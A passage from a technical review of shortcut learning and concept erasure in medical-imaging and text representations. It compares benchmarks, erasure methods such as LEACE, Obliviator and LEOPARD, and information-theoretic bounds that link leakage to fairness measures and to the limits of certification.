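On this reading, the term does not measure dependence. If Z₁ and Z₂ are identical for every patient, their distributions match, although each part determines the other. The printed estimate then falls slightly below zero, because the average between samples includes the comparison of each patient with themselves, while the averages within samples leave it out. For independent parts with the same distribution, the estimate averages zero, so minimising it would slightly favour identical parts. It would also penalise independent parts with different distributions. The code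 that produced the results may differ from the printed formula.

### A benchmark with a known shortcut

Müller and Berens compared these measures on three datasets. They built on a preliminary study, *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024), which covered mutual information, distance correlation and adversarial classifiers. They selected the training data so that each label made up half the cases and the shortcut matched the label in 95% of cases, as at the invented hospital. To justify such a strong correlation, they cite a widely used collection of COVID-19 chest X-rays in which almost all the positive cases came from one source and the negative ones from other hospitals and periods.

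| Dataset | Label Y | Shortcut S | Training images before selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morpho-MNIST, handwritten digits | 0–4 or 5–9 | Thin or thick strokes | 39,980 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | Patient's sex | 100,014 |
| OCT, cross-sectional scans of the retina | Drusen (deposits under the retina) | Artificial filter that imitates acquisition noise | 59,756 |

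They tested every model on three versions of the test data. The original version kept the dataset's proportions, except that none of the retinal scans had the filter. In the balanced version, the label and the shortcut were unrelated. In the inverted version, 95% of cases had combinations of label and shortcut that were rare in training, so a model that relied on the shortcut would do badly.

The encoder output four numbers, two for each part. Besides ordinary training, Müller and Berens tried rebalancing, which repeats cases with rare combinations of label and shortcut until the two are unrelated. They also tried four other methods, each with and without rebalancing: an adversarial classifier with a single shared representation, and the split design with each of three penalties.

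To look for leakage, they used a nearest-neighbour probe on the balanced test data. It predicts a patient's S by a vote among the 30 patients with the most similar Z₁. The table shows the probe's results next to the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for the inverted data. Both are percentages, and guessing gives 50% on each.

| Method | Digits, AUROC | Chest, AUROC | Retina, AUROC | Digits, probe | Chest, probe | Retina, probe |
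|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88 | 46 | 74 | 80% | 85% | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 | 84% | 67% | 80% |
| Adversarial | 96 | 64 | 93 | 59% | 69% | 76% |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 96 | 72 | 92 | 55% | 61% | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 | 64% | 76% | 77% |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 98 | 85 | 98 | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| Neural estimator | 98 | 85 | 97 | 48% | 52% | 53% |
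| Neural estimator, rebalanced | 97 | 84 | 97 | 52% | 50% | 54% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 91 | 49 | 82 | 72% | 82% | 88% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, rebalanced | 97 | 77 | 93 | 98% | 60% | 96% |

### Good accuracy with a leaking representation

On the chest X-rays, ordinary training scored 79 on both the original and the balanced data but 46 on the inverted data. A developer who tested only on the first two might not have noticed how much the model relied on sex. Rebalancing raised the inverted score to 84. Distance correlation combined with rebalancing reached 85, as did the neural estimator alone. The scores varied by 3 to 5 points across the five training runs, so these three methods performed about equally well.

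Their representations were not equally invariant. After rebalancing alone, the probe still identified the patient's sex from the task part in 67% of cases, compared with 54% for distance correlation with rebalancing and 52% for the neural estimator. On the digits, rebalancing raised the inverted score from 88 to 97, but it also raised the probe's accuracy from 80% to 84%. A classifier can give little weight to a shortcut that the encoder still records, as in the experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues.

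Leakage and accuracy after a shift are only loosely related. On the chest X-rays, the probe was about as accurate against the adversarial method as against rebalancing (69% and 67%), but the adversarial method's inverted score was 20 points lower. Good accuracy after a shift is therefore not evidence of invariance, and a developer who wants to know about leakage has to measure it separately.

On the chest X-rays, distance correlation alone scored 49, barely better than ordinary training, but it reached 85 with rebalancing. The result of Funke and colleagues may explain why, since independent parts cannot both be accurate when label and shortcut match in 95% of cases. Rebalancing removes the correlation, so the penalty no longer conflicts with the task.

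The neural estimator did well without rebalancing, which is harder to explain. On the chest X-rays, the probe predicted the label from Z₁ with 80% accuracy and the sex from Z₂ with 90%. If the errors are unrelated, the two predictions would agree in about 72% of cases in data with the training proportions, so Z₁ and Z₂ cannot have been independent in that data. Either the penalty was too weak to enforce independence or the estimator missed some of the dependence, and this failure to meet the stated objective may have helped.

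Maximum mean discrepancy with rebalancing gave some of the worst leakage in the benchmark. On the retinal scans, the probe detected the filter with 96% accuracy from either part, and drusen with 85% accuracy from Z₁ and 80% from Z₂. The printed formula would encourage the two parts to have such similar contents. Müller and Berens suggest a different explanation, that kernel measures may be sensitive to how the features are distributed, and they call for further study.

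All these methods helped more when the correlation was stronger. On the digits, they gained little over ordinary training until label and shortcut matched in more than 85% of training cases. At 98%, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points on the digits and 40 to 50 on the retinal scans. The neural estimator took 501 minutes to train on the digits, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

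### Why a low probe score is not a certificate

A probe accuracy of 52% for the neural estimator is good evidence that the shortcut is no longer easy to read from Z₁, but this result is for only one probe on one population.

The population matters because the probe used balanced data. Suppose Z₁ reveals the diagnosis with 80% accuracy and nothing else about the patient's sex. In the training data, where diagnosis and sex match in 95% of cases, a classifier could guess the patient's sex from Z₁ with 77% accuracy. Conditional invariance allows this leakage, and a certificate of marginal invariance for the balanced data would not rule it out.

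Because of sampling error, a probe that scores 53% on 500 independent images could have a true accuracy of about 57%. A confidence interval can account for this, but only for that probe.

Z₁ can hide a shortcut even though it has only two numbers, because a continuous number can hold any amount of information. In the models trained with distance correlation and rebalancing, Z₁ collapsed almost to a line, so it was close to a single number. But even a single number can encode the scanner, as the encoder that adds a half for the portable scanner shows. A rule that checks the fractional part would always identify the scanner, but with a few thousand patients, a vote among the 30 nearest would do little better than chance, because patients with similar values are equally likely to have had either scanner. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact code, but a low probe score does not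 rule out the code or a milder version of it.

The split design does provide a way to write down an upper bound:

I(Z₁;S) ≤ I(Z₁;Z₂) + H(S|Z₂)

I(Z₁;S) is at most I(Z₁;Z₂) + H(S|Z₂). This holds because Z₁ shares at least as much information with Z₂ and S together as with S alone. The joint information is I(Z₁;Z₂) + I(Z₁;S|Z₂), and the second term is at most H(S|Z₂). The cross-entropy of the shortcut head is an upper bound on H(S|Z₂), apart from sampling error. A certificate would also need an upper bound on I(Z₁;Z₂), which none of the three penalties in the benchmark provides.

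Even exact independence between the parts would not rule out shortcut information in Z₁ if Z₂ captured the shortcut imperfectly. On the balanced chest X-rays, the probe identified the patient's sex from the neural estimator's Z₂ with 90% accuracy. If that is the true accuracy, H(S|Z₂) could be as high as 0.47 bits, so the inequality would still allow Z₁ to contain nearly half of the one bit needed to identify sex.

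## Erasing a known shortcut from a finished model

If a hospital receives an encoder that it cannot retrain, it can use post-hoc erasure, which leaves the encoder unchanged and adds a map from each representation Z to a new one, Z′, that should no longer contain the shortcut S. Learning the map requires a set of representations and the value of S for each, but usually no diagnoses. Most of the research goes by the name concept erasure and concerns gender or race in language models' representations of text.

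Even if Z′ is exactly independent of the scanner, this gives no protection when the user also has Z or the X-ray. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that zero information in one representation also does not determine what further training of the model can bring back.

### What linear erasure guarantees

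Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict S and then removes the direction that the classifier used from Z. It repeats both steps until a new linear classifier fails to predict S.

Suppose Z holds two numbers for each patient at the first invented hospital. A is +1 if the shadow is present and −1 if not, and B is +1 for the portable scanner and −1 for the fixed one. The first classifier uses only B, so the method removes B. The shadow still predicts the scanner 86% of the time, so the second round removes A too, leaving nothing in Z to use for the diagnosis.

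Belrose and colleagues published LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) in 2023. It uses a formula instead of repeated training and removes only one dimension when S has two values. In that case, the formula amounts to two regressions. The first predicts S from Z as a weighted sum, and the second predicts each number in Z from the first prediction. LEACE subtracts the second prediction from Z to get Z′, which has the same mean on both scanners. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) cites equal means as the condition for linear erasure.

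The theorem behind LEACE says that if all classes of S have the same mean representation, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess. It holds for any loss that is convex in the classifier's scores, such as cross-entropy. The proof is short:

1. A linear classifier gives each patient the score w·Z + b. The average score on a scanner is w·(mean of Z) + b, which is the same for both scanners.
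2. For a convex loss, the average loss in a group is at least the loss at the group's average score.
3. A classifier that gives everyone this average score therefore does at least as well, and it ignores Z.

The converse also holds for cross-entropy. If the means differ, a small weight in the direction of the difference lowers the loss.

### Equal means with different distributions

Suppose Z is a single number, normally distributed with mean 0 on both scanners, but with a standard deviation of 1 on the fixed scanner and 3 on the portable one. The means agree, so logistic regression settles on a weight of zero and guesses. Yet large values, positive or negative, are more common on the portable scanner. The two densities cross where

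z² × (1/2 − 1/18) = ln 3

which gives a threshold of about 1.57 on the size of Z. The size is below 1.57 for 88% of patients on the fixed scanner and above it for 60% of those on the portable one, so this rule has a balanced accuracy of 74%. No classifier can do better, and the total variation distance is therefore 0.48.

Even a linear rule can do better than guessing here. Predicting "portable" whenever Z exceeds 1.57 gives a balanced accuracy of 62%. The theorem still holds, because it limits a convex loss and not accuracy, but its guarantee is weaker than it sounds.

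The invented hospital shows how much weaker. Applied to the pair (A, B), LEACE leaves one informative number, A − 0.72B.

| Shadow | Scanner | Value after LEACE | Share of patients on that scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Portable | 0.28 | 86% |
| Absent | Portable | −1.72 | 14% |
| Present | Fixed | 1.72 | 14% |
| Absent | Fixed | −0.28 | 86% |

The mean is zero on both scanners, as the theorem requires. But all four values differ, so a lookup table identifies the scanner every time, and the leakage is still one bit. A linear classifier trained to diagnose the disease would place its threshold at zero and reproduce the shadow, with 90% accuracy and the same demographic parity distance as before, 0.72.

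### Matching whole distributions with a projection

Saillenfest and Lemberger propose making the whole distribution of Z′ the same for every value of S. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection that keeps r dimensions of the representation and discards the rest. Training minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the projected groups, plus a penalty that keeps the map close to a true projection. A final step replaces the learned map with the nearest exact projection.

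In practice, the method removed strong linear signals poorly, so a cascaded version runs LEACE first and then matches distributions in the remaining dimensions.

LEOPARD does not guarantee that training will reach zero discrepancy. It also assumes that all the information about S lies in a subspace that a projection can remove. At the invented hospital, this assumption fails for the pair (A, B) because every direction in it depends on the scanner. Only removing both numbers would make Z′ independent of the scanner.

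Saillenfest and Lemberger tested LEOPARD on Bias in Bios, a dataset of about 400,000 short biographies. The task is to predict a person's profession, and the attribute to erase is gender. BERT represents each biography in 768 dimensions. From the original representation, neural-network probes recovered gender with 99.4% accuracy, and a classifier predicted profession with 80.0% accuracy. With 150 dimensions left, accuracy was 55.9% for gender and 65.5% for profession. With 50 left, it was 54.1% for both. Always guessing the larger gender group would be right 53.5% of the time, so going from 150 to 50 dimensions brought gender accuracy 1.8 points closer to chance but lowered profession accuracy by 11.4 points.

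### Obliviator

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) replaces the projection with a neural network. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which detects correlation between f(Z′) and g(S) for smooth functions f and g. In the equal-means example, a function that rises with the size of Z would show the dependence. The calculation resembles distance correlation, with kernel values in place of distances. For suitable kernels, HSIC is zero on the whole population only if the variables are independent.

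Earlier kernel methods mapped Z into a space of such functions and applied linear erasure there. Akbari and colleagues point out that this protects only against linear classifiers in that particular space. Obliviator instead looks for a Z′ on which no later choice of f succeeds. It repeats two steps:

- A small network learns to lower the HSIC between its output and S while keeping the output dependent on the original representation, on the current input and, if labels are available, on Y.
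- An eigenvalue calculation finds functions of the network's output that have zero estimated covariance with S and as much as possible with the variables to be kept. The values of these functions become the next input.

The steps are gradual because training one network in a single pass did not achieve full erasure. Akbari and colleagues report that probe performance fell close to chance on all their datasets, but acknowledge that a theoretical guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure remains an open problem.

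They also measured how the harm from erasure depends on the correlation between label and shortcut. The data were tweets, with sentiment as the label and race, inferred from dialect, as S. They selected tweets so that one dialect made up a given share of the happy tweets and the other dialect made up the same share of the sad ones. They continued erasing until probes recovered race with 55% accuracy.

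| Share of the matching dialect | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | Sentiment accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to skewed samples, which bias the estimate of HSIC. However, part of the loss is unavoidable. In the last row, if happy and sad tweets are equally common, Zhao and Gordon's limit caps the accuracy of any classifier independent of race at 70%. The accuracy achieved is well below that cap, so the rest of the loss must come from the method or the original representation.

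### An encoder and decoder that receive the shortcut

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, aim to remove S and nothing else. An encoder computes Z′ from the original representation, which plays the part of X in their theory, and a decoder reconstructs X from Z′ and S. The training loss is

reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(Z′,S)

As in Moyer and colleagues' method, the decoder already receives S, so Z′ does not need to contain it. The decoder can also convert a representation from one value of S to another.

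The guarantee rests on a model of the data in which X is a one-to-one function of S and a hidden remainder U, and U is independent of S. If reconstruction is perfect and Z′ is independent of S, Simai and colleagues prove that

I(X;Z′) = H(X|S) = H(U)

No other deterministic representation that is independent of S can retain more about X. They call this property perfect nonlinear guardedness.

The theorem assumes that Z′ is independent of S and proves that Z′ preserves everything else. It therefore gives no limit on leakage when training does not fully achieve independence. A second result, for imperfect reconstruction, shows that a small reconstruction error means a small error in recovering U if U depends on X in a stable way. That result does not require Z′ to be independent of S, so it does not limit leakage either.

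Retaining as much information as possible about X can also be the wrong aim. Suppose X is the pair (A, B). Whether shadow and scanner agree can serve as U, since they agree for 86% of patients on either machine. The shadow A itself cannot, because it depends on the scanner. If Z′ records only this agreement, it is independent of the scanner, and the decoder can reconstruct the shadow from Z′ and the scanner type, so both conditions of the theorem hold. Yet the agreement rate is also 86% both for patients with the disease and for those without it, so Z′ carries no information about the disease. Converting a patient from one scanner to the other would also flip the shadow.

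On real text the method kept much more, probably because most of the evidence for a profession has little to do with gender. The table gives results for BERT representations of Bias in Bios. Simai and colleagues measured the figures for Obliviator and their own method, and Saillenfest and Lemberger measured those for LEOPARD.

| Method | Accuracy of gender probes | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
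| No erasure | 99.4% | 80% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Encoder and decoder | about 56% | about 74% |

The rows are not fully comparable. The LEOPARD figures are averages over five runs with standard probes. For the other methods, Simai and colleagues used a network with five hidden layers, took its highest accuracy over three attempts, and reported the best trade-off from five erasure runs.

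They also simulated data in which U and S were dependent. Probes stayed at chance however strong the dependence was, but Z′ gradually lost the part of U related to S. This agrees with the loss that Akbari and colleagues measured.

### How probes can mislead

All the erasure figures above come from probes. Elazar and Goldberg found in 2018 that new classifiers could recover demographic attributes from text representations after adversarial training, and post-hoc erasure has the same problem. When Akbari and colleagues tried a single deep network without the eigenvalue step, their neural probes fell to chance, while a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw very irregular boundaries, still recovered S with about 80% accuracy. After they reduced the number of dimensions with the eigenvalue step, the neural probes did about as well as the support vector machine, so the probes had initially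 missed S because they were hard to train.

A map that users can invert removes no information, even if it makes probes less accurate. Simai and colleagues tested one that gives a language model's internal states the same mean and covariance for toxic and non-toxic prompts. New probes recovered toxicity with 71.3% accuracy from the altered states and 84.9% after the researchers inverted the map. Accuracy on the original states was 86.8%.

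Relying on a probe can also cause erasure to remove the wrong direction. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues argued that a probe for S tends to use other features correlated with S, so removing whatever the probe uses may damage the task and leave S behind. For example, with the pair (A, B), a least-squares probe for the scanner with a penalty of half the sum of its squared weights gives B a weight of 0.57 and A a weight of 0.21, although B alone identifies the scanner. Removing that direction leaves roughly 0.94A − 0.34B, which mixes the two and still takes a different value for each combination of shadow and scanner.

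Researchers have responded in several ways, all of which strengthen the evidence but do not amount to a certificate. The simplest is to use more kinds of probe and report the most successful. Akbari and colleagues take the highest accuracy from three neural networks and seven support vector machines. Simai and colleagues added three more kinds of probe, and on one set of tweets accuracy depended on the kind used. A neural network recovered race with 52.9% accuracy, a support vector machine with 56.0% and a nearest-neighbour probe with 57.3%, against 50.1% for guessing.

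Akbari and colleagues also check whether a flexible probe can fit its own training data. If it cannot, the problem is probably that the groups overlap, not just that the probe generalises poorly. They caution that the probe's flexibility must be chosen carefully, because a flexible enough probe can fit almost any finite sample in many dimensions.

Saillenfest and Lemberger report description length, which measures how much effort a probe needs to predict S. A greater length should mean better erasure, but description length and probe accuracy can point to different conclusions. On Bias in Bios, LEOPARD with 50 dimensions had a shorter length than an earlier method called FaRM (193.5 versus 236.9 kilobits), which suggests more leakage, but it also had a lower probe accuracy (54.1% versus 58.8%), which suggests less.

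Simai and colleagues also test, without a probe, whether Z′ and S are independent. They compute HSIC on held-out data and compare it with its values after each of 500 random shuffles of S. If Z′ and S were independent, the test would wrongly report dependence in about one in 20 samples. They run the test on 20 separate samples of each size from two sets of tweets.

| Representation | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
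|---|---|---|---|
| Original, either set | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Erased, first set | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Erased, second set | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

An auditor with 1,000 tweets would have found no dependence in the erased representations. At least half of the 5,000-tweet samples revealed it, so the theorem's independence assumption did not hold. A larger sample can expose leakage, but for most continuous representations no finite sample can prove independence without further assumptions.

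## From mutual information to a limit on every downstream model

Even if an auditor knew I(Z;S) exactly, a hospital would still want to know how well a classifier could recognise the scanner, or how much more often one scanner's patients could get a positive diagnosis. The data-processing inequality guarantees that a classifier's output contains no more information about S than Z does, but as Gupta and colleagues point out, this alone implies nothing about demographic parity. To answer the hospital's questions, the auditor must convert nats to error rates, which total variation distance makes possible.

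### The best possible predictor

Let P₁ be the distribution of Z for patients on the portable scanner and P₀ its distribution for those on the fixed one. A classifier of the scanner says "portable" for some set A of representations. It is right for a share P₁(A) of patients on the portable scanner and a share 1 − P₀(A) of those on the fixed one, so its balanced accuracy is

½ × P₁(A) + ½ × (1 − P₀(A)) = ½ + ½ × (P₁(A) − P₀(A))

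The largest possible value of P₁(A) − P₀(A) is the total variation distance, D. The best predictor therefore has a balanced accuracy of ½ + ½ × D. It predicts "portable" wherever Z is more probable on the portable scanner than on the fixed one. Adding randomness cannot improve on this, because a randomized predictor's balanced accuracy is an average of the balanced accuracies of fixed rules.

The same calculation limits the demographic parity distance of any diagnostic classifier. If A is the set of representations that the classifier labels "disease", this distance is |P₁(A) − P₀(A)|, which is at most D. Some classifier always reaches this limit, because a user could relabel the best scanner predictor's output as a diagnosis.

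The total variation distance D equals the largest demographic parity distance that any yes-or-no classifier built on Z can have. Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023), in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, decide against using total variation because they know of no function that relates it to demographic parity. This equality provides that relation, but D is hard to compute for a neural encoder.

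### From nats to distance

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions, in nats, is at least twice the square of their total variation distance. Let p be the share of patients on the portable scanner and P the distribution of Z over all patients. The conversion has three steps:

1. Mutual information is the average divergence of each group from the whole population, I(Z;S) = p × KL(P₁ ‖ P) + (1 − p) × KL(P₀ ‖ P).
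2. P is a mixture of P₁ and P₀, so its distance is (1 − p)D from P₁ and pD from P₀.
3. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each divergence gives I(Z;S) ≥ 2p(1 − p)²D² + 2(1 − p)p²D² = 2p(1 − p)D².

For groups of equal size, D is therefore at most √(2I). The encoder that outputs only the shadow leaks 0.42 bits, or 0.29 nats, so D can be at most 0.76. Its true value is 0.72, so the limit is fairly tight here. When I is above 0.5 nats, the limit is vacuous because it exceeds 1, the largest value D can take.

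Useful guarantees require very little leakage. To show that no classifier can recognise the scanner with balanced accuracy above 55%, the auditor needs D ≤ 0.10 and hence I(Z;S) ≤ 0.005 nats. That is less than 1% of the 0.69 nats needed to identify the scanner.

The requirement is stricter when one scanner is rare, because its patients contribute little to the average. If only 5% of patients were on the portable scanner, a leakage of 0.005 nats would allow a distance of up to 0.23. The same is true for conditional invariance. At the invented hospital, each disease group contains half the patients and has a 95 to 5 split between scanners, so guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.10 within each group would require I(Z;S|Y) ≤ ½ × 0.095 × 0.10², or about 0.0005 nats.

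### Gupta's theorem and a factor of four

Gupta and colleagues prove a similar result. For a binary S and any classifier built on Z with demographic parity distance d,

I(Z;S) ≥ (1 − p) × f(pd) + p × f((1 − p)d)

where f(V) is the larger of

ln((2 + V)/(2 − V)) − 2V/(2 + V) and V²/2 + V⁴/36 + V⁶/288

The function comes from a 1975 paper by Toussaint. Its V²/2 term alone gives Pinsker's inequality, and the other terms strengthen the bound when V is large. V is the absolute difference between two distributions, summed over all values of Z. It runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the total variation distance.

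The proof shows that d is at most V and substitutes d for V, but d is in fact at most V/2. Both distributions add up to one, so the total amount by which P₁ exceeds P₀ in some places equals the total amount by which it falls short elsewhere. V is the sum of these two equal amounts, and the difference in positive answers cannot exceed one of them. A stronger version of the theorem therefore has 2pd and 2(1 − p)d inside f.

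Luo and colleagues use the published version. In their appendix, they define f for values from 0 to 2 but insert pd and (1 − p)d without doubling them. On the Adult census dataset, with p estimated at 0.668, they want every classifier to have a demographic parity distance of at most 0.2.

| Conversion | Largest I(Z;S) that guarantees a distance of at most 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Published theorem | 0.0044 nats |
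| Pinsker's inequality, 2p(1 − p)D² | 0.0177 nats |
| Gupta's theorem with doubled arguments | 0.0178 nats |

For small V, f(V) is close to V²/2, so doubling V multiplies the result by about four. The published threshold is valid but stricter than necessary, because keeping I(Z;S) below 0.0044 nats actually guarantees a distance of at most 0.1. Luo and colleagues call their own constraint overly conservative, and this factor of about four is part of why it is.

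Luo and colleagues also cite a case from Gupta's plots in which I(Z;S) was about 0.035 nats and the measured parity distance was about 0.15. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.15, the published theorem would require I(Z;S) to be no more than 0.0025 nats, and the doubled version no more than about 0.010. Luo and colleagues conclude that 0.035 would be enough to keep the distance to 0.15, but one encoder cannot show this, because another with the same group sizes could leak 0.035 nats and have a distance of almost 0.28.

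### A shortcut with many values

Suppose S records which of ten equally common scanner models took the X-ray. The demographic parity distance d is then the largest difference between any two scanner models. Gupta and colleagues extend their theorem to this case by replacing the group shares with the share of the rarest group, α, which gives I(Z;S) ≥ f(αd). Here α is 0.1, so guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.2 would require leakage of at most 0.0002 nats.

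Applying Pinsker's inequality only to the two groups being compared gives a better result. Their distances from the overall distribution must add up to at least d, and the smallest leakage compatible with this is

I(Z;S) ≥ 2pᵢpⱼd²/(pᵢ + pⱼ)

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of the two groups. For ten equal groups, the threshold rises to 0.004 nats, twenty times the earlier figure.

An auditor may instead ask how often someone could name the right model. Fano's inequality answers this for any number of values, k. Suppose the best guess from Z is wrong with probability e. Whether the guess is right has an entropy of h(e) = e × ln(1/e) + (1 − e) × ln(1/(1 − e)). If it is wrong, k − 1 values remain, with an entropy of at most ln(k − 1). Therefore

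H(S) − I(Z;S) ≤ h(e) + e × ln(k − 1)

With ten equally common scanner models and a leakage of 0.1 nats, no classifier can identify the scanner model correctly more than about 26% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With two equally common scanners, the last term of the inequality disappears. For the shadow-only encoder, the inequality then gives a maximum accuracy of 86%, which is the true value, while Pinsker's inequality gives 88%.

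Zheng and Li also prove an upper bound on any adversary's chance of inferring S, and this bound falls as I(Z;S) falls. They bound demographic disparity separately, using the mutual information between the model's predictions and S.

### Where the conversion is loose

Suppose half the patients are on each scanner and 5% of X-rays carry a visible mark identifying the scanner. The encoder outputs the scanner type for these images and a blank for the rest. The leakage is 0.05 × 0.69, or about 0.035 nats, which gives a distance of at most 0.26 and a balanced accuracy of at most 63%. The true distance is 0.05, so the best possible predictor has a balanced accuracy of 52.5%.

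A better formula based on I(Z;S) alone could not close this gap, because it would also have to hold for other encoders that leak about as much. For example, an encoder that outputs a single bit matching the scanner for 63% of patients on either machine also leaks about 0.035 nats, but its true distance is 0.26.

The difference comes from how the leakage is spread over patients. For a given output, let (1 + t)/2 be the probability of the more likely scanner. Then t is 0 when the output reveals nothing about the scanner and 1 when it identifies the scanner. With equal groups, D is the average of t over all patients. An output reduces the uncertainty about the scanner by at least t²/2 nats and at most t bits. The true distance D therefore lies between I(Z;S) in bits and √(2I) with I in nats.

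For these two encoders, the range is 0.05 to 0.26. The first encoder is at 0.05 because it reveals everything about a few patients, and the second is at 0.26 because it reveals a little about every patient.

### What an average hides

For the 5% of patients with marked X-rays, the representation fully reveals the scanner, and a downstream classifier could base its diagnosis entirely on that. If most marked X-rays came from one ward, a certificate for the whole hospital would offer that ward little protection.

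Researchers in privacy and security have developed measures of worst-case leakage. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) study side channels, such as keystroke timing that can help someone guess a password. They argue that mutual information can rank systems wrongly, and give an example from Smith. Suppose one system reveals all of a random 64-bit identifier when it is divisible by eight and otherwise outputs a constant, while another always reveals nine bits. The first has lower mutual information, about 8.2 bits against 9, but an adversary can guess the whole identifier at least one time in eight from the first system and only one time in 2⁵⁵ from the second.

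Their measure, maximal leakage, considers an adversary who wants to guess some discrete quantity that depends on S, possibly with added randomness. It compares the chance of a correct guess with and without Z, takes the largest ratio over all such quantities, and reports its logarithm. For discrete variables this equals

L(S→Z) = ln Σ_z max_s P(z|s)

Maximal leakage is never below mutual information and can exceed any fixed multiple of it. It depends on which values of S occur but not on how common they are, so a rare scanner counts as much as a common one.

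For two scanners, the sum in the formula is 1 + D, so the maximal leakage is L = ln(1 + D), which determines the distance D exactly. The encoder that reveals 5% of patients has a distance of 0.05 and a maximal leakage of ln 1.05, or 0.049 nats. With ten equally common scanner models, a maximal leakage of 0.1 nats would limit the chance of naming the right one to about 11%, whereas the same amount of mutual information allows up to 26%.

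But maximal leakage takes the worst case only over what the adversary wants to guess. It still averages over outputs, and Issa and colleagues explicitly assume that a revealing output is acceptable if it is rare enough. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, consider this potentially insufficient in fields such as healthcare. They define the leakage of a single output z as

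ℓ(S→z) = ln max_s P(s|z)/P(s)

which is the largest factor by which seeing z raises the probability of any value of S, on a logarithmic scale. In the 5% example it is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for each marked image and 0 for each blank.

| Encoder | Mutual information | True distance | Maximal leakage | Largest leakage of any output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the scanner for 5% of patients | 0.035 nats | 0.05 | 0.049 nats | 0.69 nats |
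| Matches the scanner for 63% of patients | 0.035 nats | 0.26 | 0.23 nats | 0.23 nats |

Which encoder leaks more depends on the measure. The second is worse if a hospital is concerned about the overall difference between scanners, and the first is worse if it wants to protect every patient.

### Guarantees for every output

Saeidian and colleagues propose several guarantees based on the leakage of single outputs. The strictest requires ℓ(S→z) ≤ ε for every output that can occur. *Extremal Mechanisms for Pointwise Maximal Leakage* calls this kind of limit an almost-sure guarantee. With two equally common scanners and ε = ln 1.1, it implies that nobody could be more than 55% sure which scanner was used for any patient, and that D ≤ 0.10.

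A weaker guarantee allows leakage above ε with probability δ. The 5% encoder meets it with ε = 0 and δ = 0.05. Saeidian and colleagues show that later processing can break this guarantee. For example, a classifier might output "no" for images marked as coming from the fixed scanner and "yes" for all others. A "yes" then raises the probability of the portable scanner from 50% to 51.3%, so the classifier leaks something about every patient. Later processing cannot break the strict guarantee or a related one that Saeidian and colleagues define, event maximal leakage.

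*A Tight Context-aware Privacy Bound for Histogram Publication* (2025) notes that pointwise maximal leakage also satisfies inequalities for combining outputs. These would matter for a patient with several X-rays.

Like the bottleneck's penalty on I(X;Z), the strict guarantee can cover shortcuts that nobody has named, because ℓ(S→z) ≤ ℓ(X→z) and enough noise in the encoder can limit ℓ(X→z) for every output z. Both have the drawback that they also limit what Z can reveal about the disease. If half the patients have the disease, a limit of ln 1.1 on ℓ(X→z) would prevent any classifier built on Z from diagnosing it with more than 55% accuracy.

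## Why a finite sample cannot certify most neural encoders

To use any of these conversions, an auditor needs an upper limit on the leakage of a real encoder. But the auditor has only a sample of patients, and for most neural encoders, a sample of any realistic size is consistent with both no leakage and complete leakage.

### Two populations that look the same

Suppose an encoder gives every X-ray its own representation, as encoders with continuous outputs usually do. Consider two populations, each with 10¹² equally likely X-rays. In the first, a new coin toss for each patient decides the scanner, so the representation Z is independent of the scanner S and the total variation distance D is 0. In the second, a single coin toss for each possible X-ray fixed its scanner in advance. Anyone who knew the results of those tosses could identify the scanner from Z every time, so D is 1.

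An auditor samples 10,000 patients. The chance that at least two of them have the same X-ray is about 1 in 20,000. If no two do, a sample from either population consists of 10,000 different representations, each paired with the result of a fair coin toss, and no analysis can distinguish the populations.

A 95% certificate must return 1 for at least 95% of samples from the second population, whatever the tosses. It will then also return 1 for about 95% of samples from the first population, where nothing leaks, so the certificate is vacuous even for a perfectly invariant encoder.

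The second population is unrealistic because a real scanner leaves traces that similar images share, which is why probes work. But an auditor who rules it out is assuming that the scanner varies smoothly with Z, and by the same argument, the sample cannot confirm that assumption.

### A limit on lower bounds

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on what a sample can establish in the other direction. Suppose a procedure takes N samples of two variables and returns a number that, for every possible distribution, is no larger than the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. Then for N ≥ 50, whatever the distribution, the number is at most

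2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 96%. For 10,000 samples the ceiling is 23.4 nats, even if the true value is in the hundreds.

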